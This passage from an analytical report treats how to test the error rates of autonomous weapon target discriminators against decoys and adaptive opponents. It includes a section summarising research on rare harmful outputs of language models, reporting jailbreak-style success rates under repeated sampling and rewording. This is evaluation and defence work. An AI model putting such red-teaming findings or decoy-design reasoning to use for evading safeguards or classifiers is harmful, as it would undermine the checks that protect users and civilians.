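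Butler and Finelli reached the same conclusion at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Their example is a flight-control system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy on a test bench would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would take an average of 114 years.

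Most requirements for a target discriminator would be much looser. Showing an error rate below 1 in 1,000 takes almost 3,000 independent trials, which is expensive but possible. Showing a rate below one in a million would take about three million, too many to run as live trials.

Butler and Finelli allow an exception for systems that rarely receive inputs in service but can process them quickly in a test. If a system handles one input a month and takes a tenth of a second to process it, testing could establish a one-in-a-billion failure rate in about 16 days. A discriminator's software is closer to this kind of system than flight-control software is, since a computer can run it on stored images much faster than a weapon meets real objects. But Butler and Finelli add that checking whether each answer is correct often takes longer than producing it. Checking a discriminator's answers requires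 knowing what every object was, and tests on stored images would miss any new fault in the sensor.

Engineers also cannot count on reaching a low error rate by fixing faults as they find them. In Littlewood and Strigini's figures for a military-style command and control system, the average running time between failures grew from 289 to 1,054 units, a factor of less than four, while the total testing time grew from 6,380 to 74,364, a factor of almost 12. Engineers find the frequent faults first, so each remaining fault takes longer to appear, and fixing it lowers the error rate less.

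A supplier's good record is limited evidence that its next system will succeed. If a company has delivered ten systems, all successful, and nothing else is known about its methods, Littlewood and Strigini's formula gives an 11 in 12 chance that the next one will succeed. The formula assumes that the next system resembles the previous ones, but software engineers have no accepted way to measure that resemblance.

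The same calculation applies to driverless cars. American drivers had about 1.09 fatal accidents per 100 million miles in 2013. The research organisation RAND calculated that a driverless car would need to drive 275 million miles without a fatal accident to show, with 95% confidence, that its fatal accident rate was no higher than that. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) reports that by 2020 Waymo had driven a little over 20 million autonomous miles on public roads and simulated more than 10 billion.

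### Using what is known before the test

RAND's calculation leaves out anything known about the car before it reached the road. Bayesian inference includes that knowledge through a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible error rate before the test. The assessor then updates the prior with the test results. When a test produces few or no errors, the conclusion depends heavily on the shape of the prior, which nobody can justify in detail.

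Conservative Bayesian inference requires less prior information. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) uses a version in which the assessor states only a partial belief, such as 90% confidence that the error rate is no higher than 1 in 10,000. Infinitely many priors fit that belief, so the method finds the one that gives the lowest confidence after the test and reports that confidence.

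Suppose the requirement is an error rate below 1 in 1,000 and the test is free of errors. The least favourable prior then has only two points. It puts the whole 90% on a rate of exactly 1 in 10,000, the worst that the stated belief allows. It puts the other 10% just above 1 in 1,000, because a discriminator that only just breaks the requirement is the bad one most likely to survive the test. If *θ* is the prior confidence, *ε* the rate it refers to and *p* the required rate, the confidence after *n* clean trials is at least

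*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]

After 830 trials without an error, this confidence reaches 95%. The better discriminator would have a 92% chance of making no errors in that many trials, and the worse one would have a 44% chance. The number of trials saved depends on how confident the evaluator was before testing.

| Confidence before the test that the rate is at most 1 in 10,000 | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence that it is below 1 in 1,000 |
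|---|---|
| 90% | 830 |
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 10% | 5,710 |
| No prior used | 2,995 |

In this example the method saves trials only if the assessor starts with more than about 56% confidence. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern for cars. With 90% prior confidence that a car was 100 times safer than a human driver, the 275 million miles fell to 69 million, and with 10% they rose to 476 million. The comparison is rough because the two kinds of confidence mean different things, but people use both to make the same decision.

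The hard part is justifying the 90%. Zhao and colleagues accept evidence from design reviews, mathematical verification, simulation and the history of similar systems. They would start with the share of similar systems, checked in similar ways, that later proved free of safety faults, then lower it somewhat in case the data are poor. A driverless car may have a simple emergency-stop system that engineers can verify by ordinary methods. A weapon might have a simple rule against firing outside a set area. That rule could justify strong confidence that the weapon won't fire at objects outside the area, but no confidence about decoys inside it. For the classifier itself, the assessor would need to know how similar discriminators had performed in service, and the records from Iraq and Kosovo show that people rarely find that out.

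With the belief above, the method also cannot support a claim that the error rate is below 1 in 20,000, however many clean trials are run, because the assessor gave no reason to think the rate was lower than 1 in 10,000.

The number of trials it requires also rises sharply after an error. If the assessor adds that the rate cannot be lower than one in a million, and the discriminator makes one error, the trials needed rise from 830 to about 7,660, more than the 4,740 needed without a prior. The least favourable prior now puts the 90% on a rate of one in a million. A discriminator that good would hardly ever make an error in a test of this size, so the error is strong evidence that the true rate is higher.

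Research on the method continues. Salako and Muhammad (2025, *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*) work out the lowest probability that software will run without failure over a stated future period, which is closer to what a commander wants to know before launching 50 weapons. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes preliminary work on classifiers and a proposal to deploy vehicles in stages, starting with limited use and with each safe stage providing evidence for a larger one. An army could do the same with a weapon, but only if it could establish after each stage what the weapon had hit.

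### Three thousand pictures of thirty vehicles

All these figures assume that trials are independent, and tests of image classifiers often break that assumption. Suppose testers photograph 30 decoys 100 times each and the discriminator classifies all 3,000 pictures correctly. If it recognises one picture of an inflatable launcher, it will probably recognise another taken two metres to the left, so the 3,000 results are not independent.

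A common approximation divides the number of pictures by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of pictures per decoy and *r* is the correlation between errors on pictures of the same decoy. The result is the number of independent trials that would carry about as much information.

| Correlation between pictures of one decoy | Equivalent independent trials | Upper limit on the error rate at 95% confidence |
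|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 0.1 | 275 | 1.1% |
| 0.5 | 59 | 4.9% |
| 1 | 30 | 9.5% |

Even a correlation of 0.1 makes the limit about ten times worse. Testers cannot measure the correlation from a test without errors, because they have no errors to check for clustering. They would have to estimate it from earlier versions' errors or assume a cautious value.

Trials run in sequence can also be correlated. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) lists several reasons. Conditions may drift into a region where the software fails and stay there for a while, or one failure may corrupt the program's memory and cause the next. A drone that circles a well-placed decoy might misidentify it on every pass.

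When Salako and Zhao allowed for such clustering, they found that good test results can eventually lower an assessor's confidence. In a simplified case, the assessor considers only two possibilities. The assessor thinks it 99% likely that the discriminator is acceptable and errs independently in an average of one trial in 1,000. The assessor thinks it 1% likely that the discriminator fails in every trial when there is snow on the ground, which is a tenth of the year, and never at other times. If the testers do all their trials in one season, the second discriminator has a 90% chance of a clean record however long the test lasts, while the first becomes less likely to have one as trials are added. A long enough clean record therefore makes the assessor more inclined to suspect the second.

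After 1,000 clean trials, the probability that the discriminator is snow-blind rises from 1% to about 2%. After 5,000 it is about 57%, and after 10,000 it is over 99%. A real assessor would also consider that the discriminator might be excellent, so the probability would rise less. Still, a long run of clean trials from a single week on one range should make an assessor ask how varied the trials were.

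Salako and Zhao also found cases in which assuming independence does no harm, so a test is not automatically invalid when its trials are dependent. In doubtful cases, the tester can usually use more decoys and take fewer pictures of each. A tester with time for 3,000 pictures learns more from ten pictures each of 300 decoys than from 100 each of 30, and still more if the decoys come from different makers and stand in different places. If the range owns only one inflatable launcher, thousands of passes can show how well the discriminator recognises that decoy, but they provide very little evidence about how well it recognises inflatables in general.

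### Sampling the dangerous cases more often

Ruling out a high error rate is cheaper than measuring a low one. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, give the number of random trials needed to estimate an error rate *μ* with a relative error of *e*:

*N* > (1 − *μ*) / (*μ* × *e*²)

Estimating an error rate of 1 in 1,000 with a relative error of 10% takes about 100,000 trials. For a rate of one in a billion, it takes about 100 billion. Most of these trials are wasted on situations the system handles easily, so researchers have looked for ways to concentrate on the difficult ones and still estimate the overall error rate.

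The main technique is importance sampling. Testers choose situations from a distribution *q* that favours difficult cases, instead of the operational profile *p*, and then correct for the bias by giving each trial a weight:

*w*ᵢ = *p*(*x*ᵢ) / *q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *x*ᵢ is the situation in trial *i*. If *c*ᵢ is 1 when the trial ends in an error and 0 when it does not, the estimated error rate is

(1/*n*) × (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*c*ₙ)

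For example, suppose fog occurs in 1% of encounters. The discriminator errs in 10% of foggy trials and 0.01% of clear ones, so its true error rate is about 0.11%. In 1,000 random trials, the testers would expect about ten in fog and only one error, too few for a useful estimate. Instead they run 500 trials in fog and 500 in clear weather, weighting each foggy trial by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02 and each clear one by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. They would expect about 50 errors in fog and probably none in clear weather, which gives an estimate of 50 × 0.02 / 1,000 = 0.1%.

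A single error in clear weather would count as much as 99 errors in fog and would triple the estimate. This weighting is correct on average, but it makes the estimate erratic when the testers have misjudged where the errors are. If they run no trials in clear weather, the estimate leaves out every error that occurs there. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer, 2024) states that the trial distribution *q* must be above zero wherever a failure is possible under the operational profile *p*. Drawing some of the trials from the operational profile itself, as Corso and colleagues describe, limits how erratic the estimate can become.

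The ideal *q* would contain only failures, in their natural proportions. Testers have to approximate this distribution, because knowing it exactly would require already knowing the error rate.

### Predicting where a system will fail

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) at DeepMind trained a neural network to predict failures. They tested it on a simulated car, which failed if it hit a wall, and a simulated human figure, which failed if it fell over. The fully trained figure fell about once in 110,000 attempts, far too rarely for the network to learn from its falls. But earlier versions of the figure had fallen often during training, and the network learned from those falls which starting positions were dangerous, without extra trials.

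To find a failure, the program drew many starting positions at random, picked the one that the network rated most dangerous, and ran the simulation from there. The median number of attempts needed was 33 for the figure, compared with 110,000 using random starting positions, and five for the car, compared with 1,000. When the two methods were compared on each trained system separately, the median reduction in attempts was about 3,100-fold for the figure and 198-fold for the car.

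To estimate a probability, the program drew random starting positions and kept each one with a probability equal to the square root of its predicted danger. It ran the simulation from the positions it kept and weighted the results as in importance sampling. Getting within a factor of three of the true rate, with 95% reliability, took 15,000 attempts instead of 510,000 for the figure, and 750 instead of 11,000 for the car. This reduction was much smaller than in the search for a failure, because a search can stop at the first failure it finds, while an estimate has to cover every kind of failure in the right proportion.

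The predictor was also good at comparing versions of the figure. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions from different stages of training. In random testing, 36 of them never fell, so the results gave no basis for choosing among those 36. The version picked with the predictor was more than three times as reliable as the one picked by random testing.

Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the method is not enough unless weak versions fail in ways related to the failures of the final one. For a discriminator, this is plausible for fog or partial cover, which probably cause errors in early and late versions alike, but much less plausible for a new type of decoy that no version has encountered. Uesato and colleagues suggest running the predictor alongside ordinary random testing, which at worst doubles the number of trials.

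A Stanford University group led by Mykel Kochenderfer has applied related methods to aviation. One test case in *Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (Moss, Kochenderfer and colleagues, 2023) is close to a target discriminator: a neural network that looks for a runway in a camera image. The researchers varied the aircraft's distance and angle of approach in a simulator and recorded whether the network missed the runway. After each round, a statistical model predicted the chance of a miss for every distance and angle, and the uncertainty of that prediction. The program then chose new tests where the prediction was uncertain, where it changed from success to failure, and where failures seemed likely in normal flying. Finally, it estimated the overall probability of a miss from the statistical model, which runs much faster than the simulator.

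An aircraft company was using this work to supplement the evidence for certifying an autonomous cargo plane with American regulators. A discriminator would be harder to assess this way, because a camouflaged launcher can vary in dozens of ways, whereas two numbers describe a landing approach fairly well. The resulting probability is also accurate only if the simulator is.

Later work by the group deals with systems that make a series of decisions, such as a drone approaching an object. Delecki and colleagues trained networks to choose a disturbance at each step based on the system's current state. In one demonstration, a controller balanced a pole. All 200 random simulations were safe, but 200 simulations with the learned disturbances included falls in both directions. Programs that only search for failures tend to keep finding the same kind, so they would probably have found falls in only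 one direction.

### Rare failures of language models

Much of the newest work concerns chatbots, because they receive so many requests, billions a day, that even very rare failures will happen. Their answers are partly random, so a chatbot can answer the same request safely thousands of times and then give a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when asked once in its most predictable setting. When the researchers drew 10,000 answers to each request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them.

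Angell and colleagues then used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal signals to make harmful answers more common, sampled from the altered model, and weighted each answer by how likely the original model was to produce it. This matched direct sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate rates of around 1 in 10,000. They also found that rewording a request in harmless-looking ways could change the rate by several orders of magnitude, so an accurate rate for one request does not reliably predict the rate for others.

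Reichherzer and colleagues also used the two versions of their code-writing model to estimate failure rates by extrapolation. Extra training had made the failure rarer, so they reversed the effect of that training and continued past the original model until the failure was common enough to count. They then worked out how fast the failure rate was changing at that point and extrapolated back to the real models. With about 1,000 labelled answers, they could estimate rates down to about 1 in 100,000, and 37 of their 41 estimates were within a factor of three of the directly measured rate. Importance sampling was more accurate when the failure took a single form. When the failure took several forms, its estimates were sometimes far off because the altered model did not reproduce all of them.

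Neither method transfers directly to an ordinary image classifier, because the only random element there is which pictures it receives. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) studied that kind of problem in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*. They fixed each model so that a given request always produced the same answer, then estimated how often random requests led to extremely long or repetitive answers. They could do this with as few as 200 requests and no access to a model's internals, and they tested models including the commercial GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

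The method breaks a rare event into a series of more common ones, and it suits discriminators because they produce a score. Suppose the weapon attacks anything that scores above 0.8. Testers simulate 500 random encounters with decoys and find that the top 10% score above 0.4. The program makes small random changes to those 50 encounters to generate 500 more that all score above 0.4, in the proportions that the operational profile implies. The top 10% of these score above 0.6. The program repeats the process with them, and 10% of the third set score above 0.8. The estimated rate of false engagements is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000, from 1,500 simulations. Testers would expect only one or two errors from the same number of random simulations.

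This works only if scores tend to rise gradually on the way to a failure. If one net pattern raises the score from 0.1 to 0.9 in a single step, the program may never come near it. Other methods have a similar weakness. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over possible inputs often finds none that trigger the rarest failures, and so returns an estimate of zero. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that leaves the model unaltered and repeatedly moves testing effort to half-finished answers that look likely to end in failure. This method also depends on a warning sign before the failure.

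### A probability or an example

A search for failures and an estimate of their probability can use the same software and simulator, so their results are easy to confuse. If a program finds a failure after five attempts, that does not mean the error rate is one in five, because the program chose which situations to test. Eshra and colleagues make the same point about automated red teaming, which finds severe failures but does not show how often they occur.

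| Method | What it can provide | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Random trials from the operational profile | An upper limit on the error rate, or an estimate if there are enough errors | Independent trials, or an allowance for correlation |
| Conservative Bayesian inference | The lowest justified confidence that the rate is below a limit | A prior belief that the assessor can defend |
| Importance sampling, with or without a failure predictor | An estimate of the error rate | Known weights, and some trials wherever errors can occur |
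| Staged sampling by score | An estimate of the error rate | Scores that rise gradually towards a failure |
| Boundary search, failure search or a red team | Examples of failure | Enough skill and effort to find them |

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) notes that a search for failures can turn up ones too rare to matter in use, or can miss common ones if it covers the wrong cases.

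Testers can sometimes estimate a minimum error rate from a single type of failure. Suppose a red team finds a net pattern that makes the discriminator attack a civilian lorry every time. If that pattern appears on one lorry in 5,000, the error rate for lorries is at least 1 in 5,000, and higher if there are other weaknesses. This estimate depends on how often the pattern appears, which an opponent who learns of the weakness can quickly change.

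## Error rates when an opponent chooses the conditions

Suppose testers try a discriminator on a mix of cases that matches last year's fighting. In 90% of the cases nobody is trying to deceive it, and it makes a false engagement 0.1% of the time. Another 9% contain decoy A, which it attacks 2% of the time. The remaining 1% contain decoy B, which it attacks 40% of the time. Its average error rate is

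(0.90 × 0.1%) + (0.09 × 2%) + (0.01 × 40%) = 0.09% + 0.18% + 0.40% = 0.67%

An opponent who uses only decoy B will draw an attack in 40% of the encounters he sets up, about 60 times the average rate. The weapon is the same and the testers made no mistake. The rate is higher because they treated the shares of 90%, 9% and 1% as fixed, and the opponent can change them.

The opponent can find out which decoy to use without seeing the software. If he puts out ten copies each of decoys A and B, he can expect the weapon to attack about four copies of B and probably none of A. The chance that it ignores all ten copies of B is only 0.6%.

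### The average and the worst case

Let *e*(*d*) be the error rate under deception method *d*, counting "no deception" as one of the methods, and let *p*(*d*) be the share of encounters in which *d* occurs. The two ways of summarising the test results are as follows.

| | Average over an operational profile | Worst case over affordable deceptions |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | Sum of *p*(*d*) × *e*(*d*) over all methods | Largest *e*(*d*) among the methods the opponent can afford |
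| Value in the example | 0.67% | 40% |
| What testers must know | How often each method occurs | Which methods the opponent could use |

An average error rate is a suitable measure of reliability in fog, glare and ordinary traffic, because nobody arranges them to make the weapon fail. It works for decoys only while the opponent keeps using them in the proportions assumed in the average.

More trials from the old profile would make the estimate of the average more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to the worst case. The estimate would stay close to 0.67%, accurate to within about 0.16 percentage points after 10,000 trials and about 0.016 after a million.

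An average does put some limit on the error rate under each method, because no method can contribute more than the whole average:

*e*(*d*) ≤ average / *p*(*d*)

Because decoy B made up only 1% of the trials, an average error rate of 0.67% shows only that the error rate against B is no higher than 67%. A deception method that made up less than 0.67% of the trials could fool the discriminator every time, and so could one that never appeared. Suppose a better discriminator does resist decoy B, and testers want to show that its error rate against B is below 5%. If they relied on the average, they would have to show an overall error rate below 0.05%, which takes about 5,990 trials without an error. Testing decoy B alone would take 59 error-free trials.

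Ukraine's air defence figures show how a high overall success rate can hide poor performance against a smaller, harder category of targets. Ukraine intercepted 90% of drones but only 17% of ballistic missiles, according to NATO figures reported in Ракурс's *Украинская ПВО перехватила 90% дронов, но только 17% баллистических ракет*. Russia launched about 8,150 drones and 211 missiles in May 2026. Even if all 211 missiles had been ballistic, those rates would give an overall success rate of 88%.

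Averages can also hide differences between attacks with the same kind of weapon. RUSI's *Iskander* counted 179 ballistic missiles that Russia fired in 50 attacks over one summer. Ukraine intercepted 67 of them, or 37%, but it intercepted none in 36 of the 50 attacks. Six engagements accounted for 52 of the 67 interceptions. The defenders may have recognised missiles that they failed to intercept, since they may have had no suitable interceptors in many places. But the 37% average would have badly misled a city that relied on it, and an attacker who knew where the interceptions had occurred could aim elsewhere.

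### Choosing against someone who is also choosing

If the discriminator stays the same, the opponent gains nothing by mixing decoys instead of always using his best one, because the average error rate across a mixture can't exceed the rate for the best decoy. Mixing becomes useful when the other side can respond. Suppose the weapon has two settings, one relying mainly on shape and the other mainly on heat, and attacks the two decoys at these rates.

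| | Decoy A | Decoy B |
|---|---|---|
| Shape setting | 2% | 40% |
| Heat setting | 21% | 2% |

If the commander always uses the shape setting, the opponent will choose decoy B and draw attacks 40% of the time. If the commander always uses the heat setting, the opponent will choose decoy A and draw attacks 21% of the time. But if the weapon picks its setting at random before each encounter, using shape a third of the time and heat two-thirds, each decoy draws an attack 14.7% of the time. Choosing at random with fixed probabilities is called a mixed strategy, and with these probabilities the opponent gains nothing by preferring one decoy to the other.

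The opponent can also use a mixed strategy. If he uses A for two-thirds of his decoys and B for one-third, he gets 14.7% whichever setting the commander chooses. Neither side can then improve its result by changing only its own strategy. In 1928 the mathematician John von Neumann proved that such a solution exists for every game in which two sides have finitely many choices and one side's gain is the other's loss.

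The opponent's mixture of decoys is an operational profile, but it depends on the discriminator's weaknesses. If engineers make the shape setting better at rejecting B, the opponent's best mixture changes. Last year's mixture was partly a response to last year's software, so testers who use it to assess a new version are assuming an opponent who has not yet reacted to that version.

Randomising also protects only against the decoys in the table. A decoy C that drew an attack 60% of the time under both settings would raise the worst case to 60%, however the commander mixed the settings. In war, one side's gain also seldom equals the other's loss, a point that *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security* (Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues, 1993) made about computer break-ins. An opponent may care about the cost of the missile he diverts, or about the political effect of a strike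 on a bus. This makes his mixture of decoys harder to predict, but the commander's 14.7% holds whichever of the two decoys he uses, and whatever his reasons.

### The worst result on a declared list

Testers cannot measure the worst case over every possible deception, but they can list specific deception methods, try each one and report the highest error rate. Other testers can repeat this, and critics can point out missing methods. The result does not cover methods outside the list. Many classifier defences did well against a fixed list of attacks before researchers broke them.

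Each entry on the list also covers many variants. "Camouflage net" could mean hundreds of patterns, and the opponent will use the most effective one they can find. Testers therefore need to give a red team time to improve each method before they measure the error rate against it.

When each method gets few trials, the highest observed error rate can be higher or lower than the true maximum. Suppose testers run 40 trials of each of 50 methods, all with a true error rate of 5%. There is an even chance that at least one method will produce six or more errors, an observed rate of at least 15%. The testers should therefore repeat the worst few methods and estimate their error rates from the fresh trials alone. A method with a true rate of 20% has an 11% chance of producing no errors in ten trials, so a method with no errors in ten trials should count as barely tested.

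### Effort before the first success

Another measure is how much effort a red team needs to fool the discriminator. Littlewood and colleagues proposed this kind of measure for computer security in 1993. Reliability engineers usually measure the time until a system fails, but a computer that nobody attacks can run for years without a break-in, so time alone is a poor measure of its security. The researchers replaced time with the attacker's effort, which includes money, skill, hours of work, studying similar systems elsewhere and bribing employees.

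If *E* is the effort needed for the next success, the security of the system is the chance that it withstands an attacker who spends effort *e*:

*R*(*e*) = P(*E* > *e*)

In the simplest case, each extra day of work has the same small chance of success, whatever has gone before. The formula then becomes

*R*(*e*) = exp(−*e* / *m*)

where *m* is the average effort to a success. Suppose red teams spend a total of 150 person-days on a discriminator without fooling it. They can then be 95% confident that *m* is more than about 50 person-days. But with an *m* of 50, an opponent who spends 50 person-days has a 63% chance of success.

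To show with 95% confidence that an opponent who works for about 50 person-days has at most a 10% chance of success, the red teams would have to work for about 1,420 person-days, 28 times as long, without a success. Access to the software can reduce this. If one day's work with the code achieved as much as 20 days without it, 71 person-days would be enough. However, nobody has measured how much this access helps against target discriminators, and an opponent who captures a weapon may gain the same advantage.

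The testers also have to define success for a deception method. A discriminator that attacks 2% of poor decoys will occasionally attack one by chance, so a single attack does not show that the red team has found a method that works. The testers might count a method as successful only if it draws an attack in at least eight of 20 fresh trials. A method with a true rate of 20% would pass that test by chance about 3% of the time.

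Littlewood and colleagues did not know whether the simple formula would hold. Success should become less likely over time because attackers try their most promising ideas first, but more likely because they learn from failed attempts. These effects may roughly cancel out if the owner faces many attackers who each make a small effort. The researchers also left open whether unlimited effort would always succeed. If not, *R*(*e*) would level off above zero.

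*Data Collection for Security Fault Forecasting* (Olovsson, Jonsson and colleagues, 1993) describes a pilot experiment at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden in which final-year students attacked a working network of 22 computers. The researchers planted no weaknesses and relied partly on the students' own accounts. They chose students of similar skill because they had no obvious way to combine skill, time and money into one number. Weapon testers would have the same difficulty. If six engineers take 30 days to fool a discriminator, that does not show how long soldiers who know how to hide tanks would take.

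*A quantitative model of the security intrusion process based on attacker behavior* (Jonsson and Olovsson, 1997) suggests, based on later experiments, that attackers go through three phases. They have little success while learning about the system, much more while trying standard methods, and little again once they have to invent new ones. In the standard phase, the times between successes fitted the simple formula. This gives some support for using the formula on known types of decoy, but not for predicting how long an opponent will take to invent a new type. The three phases also mean that a red team whose contract ends in the learning phase will make a discriminator look much stronger than it is.

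### Methods seen only once

Red teams can also record how often they find a new way to fool the discriminator. If a team keeps succeeding with the same three decoys, it may have found most of the methods it is able to find. If every success uses a different method, many more probably remain undiscovered.

The Good–Turing estimator turns this idea into a number. Suppose a red team makes 500 attempts, and 12 successful methods each appear exactly once. The estimated chance that the next attempt will reveal a new successful method is

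number of methods seen exactly once / number of attempts = 12 / 500 = 2.4%

The reasoning is to set aside each of the 500 attempts in turn and check whether its method would be new to a team that had seen only the other 499. It would be for 12 of them. According to *STADS* (2018), which applied this idea to software testing, Alan Turing developed it while breaking German Enigma codes in the Second World War. Ecologists use the same reasoning to estimate the chance that the next animal they catch will belong to a species they have not seen.

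The 2.4% chance applies only to a single attempt. An enemy who makes 100 attempts of the same kind has a 91% chance of finding at least one method that the red team missed. The estimate also does not measure how damaging that method would be. It might fool the discriminator just often enough to count as a success, or every time.

The estimate is also imprecise. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) showed that the estimator's mean squared error is at most about 0.61 to 0.62 divided by the number of attempts. With 500 attempts, the typical error could be as large as 3.5 percentage points, which is more than the estimate itself. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) uses a simple 95% upper limit as a baseline. In this example, that limit is about 25%. It is so high because it has to hold no matter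 how many rare methods there are.

Li and colleagues developed tighter limits that, unlike ordinary 95% limits, remain valid even if testers check the results after every attempt and stop when the risk seems low. On records of AI coding agents, the new limits were lower than the baseline even when the baseline was not adjusted for repeated checks.

Red teams also have to decide what counts as a new failure. One definition from Li and colleagues is that a failure is new if the existing fixes would not prevent it. If the software already rejects inflatable launchers by their lack of heat, an inflatable in a different colour would not count as new, but one with a heater inside would. A team that counted every colour separately would get a higher estimate for the same set of weaknesses.

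The most questionable assumption is that the enemy searches as the red team did. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) estimates the remaining risk only for an attacker with similar or fewer resources and tools of similar or lower efficiency. If 500 attempts all involve nets and heaters, the team will soon stop finding anything new and the estimate will fall towards zero, even though nobody has tried moving a launcher into a barn. If the team must never repeat a method, every method will appear exactly once and the estimate will be too high. Li and colleagues can correct for a difference between the test cases and real use only if the testers know how the two differ, and no red team knows how likely an enemy is to think of each idea.

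Using two independent teams can partly check how many ways of deceiving the discriminator remain undiscovered. Suppose each team finds 20 methods that work. If 15 of them are the same, the teams have probably found most of what people like them can find. If only four are the same, each team has missed 16 that the other found, and a third team would probably find more. The teams should have different backgrounds, because two groups of engineers from the same laboratory may find the same methods simply by thinking alike.

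Testers also learn very little about a method from seeing it once. *Blind-Spot Mass* (2026) extends the estimate to situations that have appeared fewer than some minimum number of times. If nine more methods in the example each appeared exactly twice, the estimated chance that the next attempt uses a method seen only once so far is 2 × 9 / 500, or 3.6%. Adding the 2.4% for new methods gives an estimated 6% of attempts for which testers would have at most one earlier example of the deception.

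### How quickly the evidence ages

All these measurements describe what red teams could do at the time of testing. After the weapon enters combat, the opponent can watch what it attacks, recover a crashed copy or record its signals. Купновицька (2026) reported in *Росія отримала сигнатури Patriot* that Russia had obtained the signatures of the American Patriot air-defence system, which could help it adapt its Iskander missiles to get past Patriot.

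The best-documented case of how fast an opponent can adapt is Excalibur, a GPS-guided artillery shell that Russian jamming caused to miss. Daniel Patt of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told Congress that the shell's success rate had fallen from 70% to 6% in six weeks, as quoted in Isegoria's *the peak efficiency of a new weapon system* (2024). Ukrainian records suggest a slower decline. According to Online.UA's *Russia's army adaptes to Western weapons on battlefield in Ukraine*, the confirmed hit rate fell between January and August 2023 from a high of 55% to 7% in July and 6% in August, while the cost of each hit rose from $300,000 to $1.9 million. A Washington Post article in the Sun Journal, based on confidential Ukrainian assessments, also described a fall "over a period of months", after which Ukraine stopped using the shells.

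The French Senate's *The Drone War* (2026) also gives six weeks as the average time between a new technology's appearance in Ukraine and the opponent's countermeasure. The report's summary calls this an estimate and does not explain the method behind it. The Canadian Press' *Drone warfare is evolving faster than armies can adapt, experts warn* (2026) repeats the figure but attributes it to the same French parliamentary work, so it is not independent support. In one case the article describes, Ukrainian forces were detecting Russian drones by sound and shooting them down with heavy machine guns, and the Russians countered simply by flying the drones 400 metres higher, out of range.

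Other changes have taken longer. Theatrum Belli's *drones epine dorsale des guerres contemporaines* describes a European Parliament report that put Ukraine's drone innovation cycles at three to six months. That is how long it takes to develop products, and countering them may take less time.

The air war of 2026 is consistent with adaptation taking months. Ukraine stopped 80% of Russian drones in December 2025 and 90% in March (Kossov 2026, *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*), partly because of its new interceptor drones. Russia responded with faster, jet-powered drones, launching about 350 in June and 1,500 in July (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi 2026, *A war of drones*). Nearly half of these got through at the beginning of the summer. By late November Ukraine was stopping 77% of them, so it had reversed much of the decline in its interception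 rate in about five months (Muchitsch 2026, *How Russia and Ukraine Keep Revising Their Weapons*).

Russia defeated the shell by jamming its navigation and outran the interceptors with faster drones, so none of these figures measures how long an army takes to find a decoy that fools a particular classifier. Finding one might take less time, since soldiers can repaint a decoy in an afternoon, or more time if they cannot tell why the weapon ignored it. Still, evidence from combat gives no reason to assume that a test result will hold for years.

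Suppose a discriminator has a 2% error rate against the best decoys in use when testing ends. The opponent then looks for a new decoy that the discriminator will attack 40% of the time. If the opponent has the same chance of finding one each week, the expected error rate in the encounters he sets up rises as follows.

| Time since the weapon was first used | Search takes 6 weeks on average | Search takes 26 weeks on average |
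|---|---|---|
| 2 weeks | 13% | 5% |
| 6 weeks | 26% | 10% |
| 12 weeks | 35% | 16% |

Error rates measured in tests start to go out of date when the opponent first meets the weapon, not when officials approve it. An army can delay this by keeping the weapon secret until it uses many copies at once, as long as the opponent does not learn about it in some other way. But until then the army has no combat evidence to show whether the tests were right, and using the weapon to get that evidence also teaches the opponent about it.

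Testing capacity limits how many deception methods and model versions testers can evaluate. On a range that manages 40 passes a day, testers can complete 1,680 in six weeks. If the discriminator makes no errors, showing an error rate below 5% takes 59 passes per deception method, so six weeks is enough for 28 methods. Sofia and colleagues point out that armed forces buy equipment over decades, while engineers can update an AI model within hours. Each new version needs new tests, so a weapon can change faster than testers can measure its error rate.

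### What the opponent can afford

A strict worst-case standard would seem to ban every weapon. An army could put out a real launcher with no missile inside, and no sensor or pilot could tell from a distance that it was a decoy. If testers allow for deceptions of unlimited quality, the worst-case error rate is close to 100% for every discriminator and every person, so testers cannot use it to tell a good weapon from a bad one.

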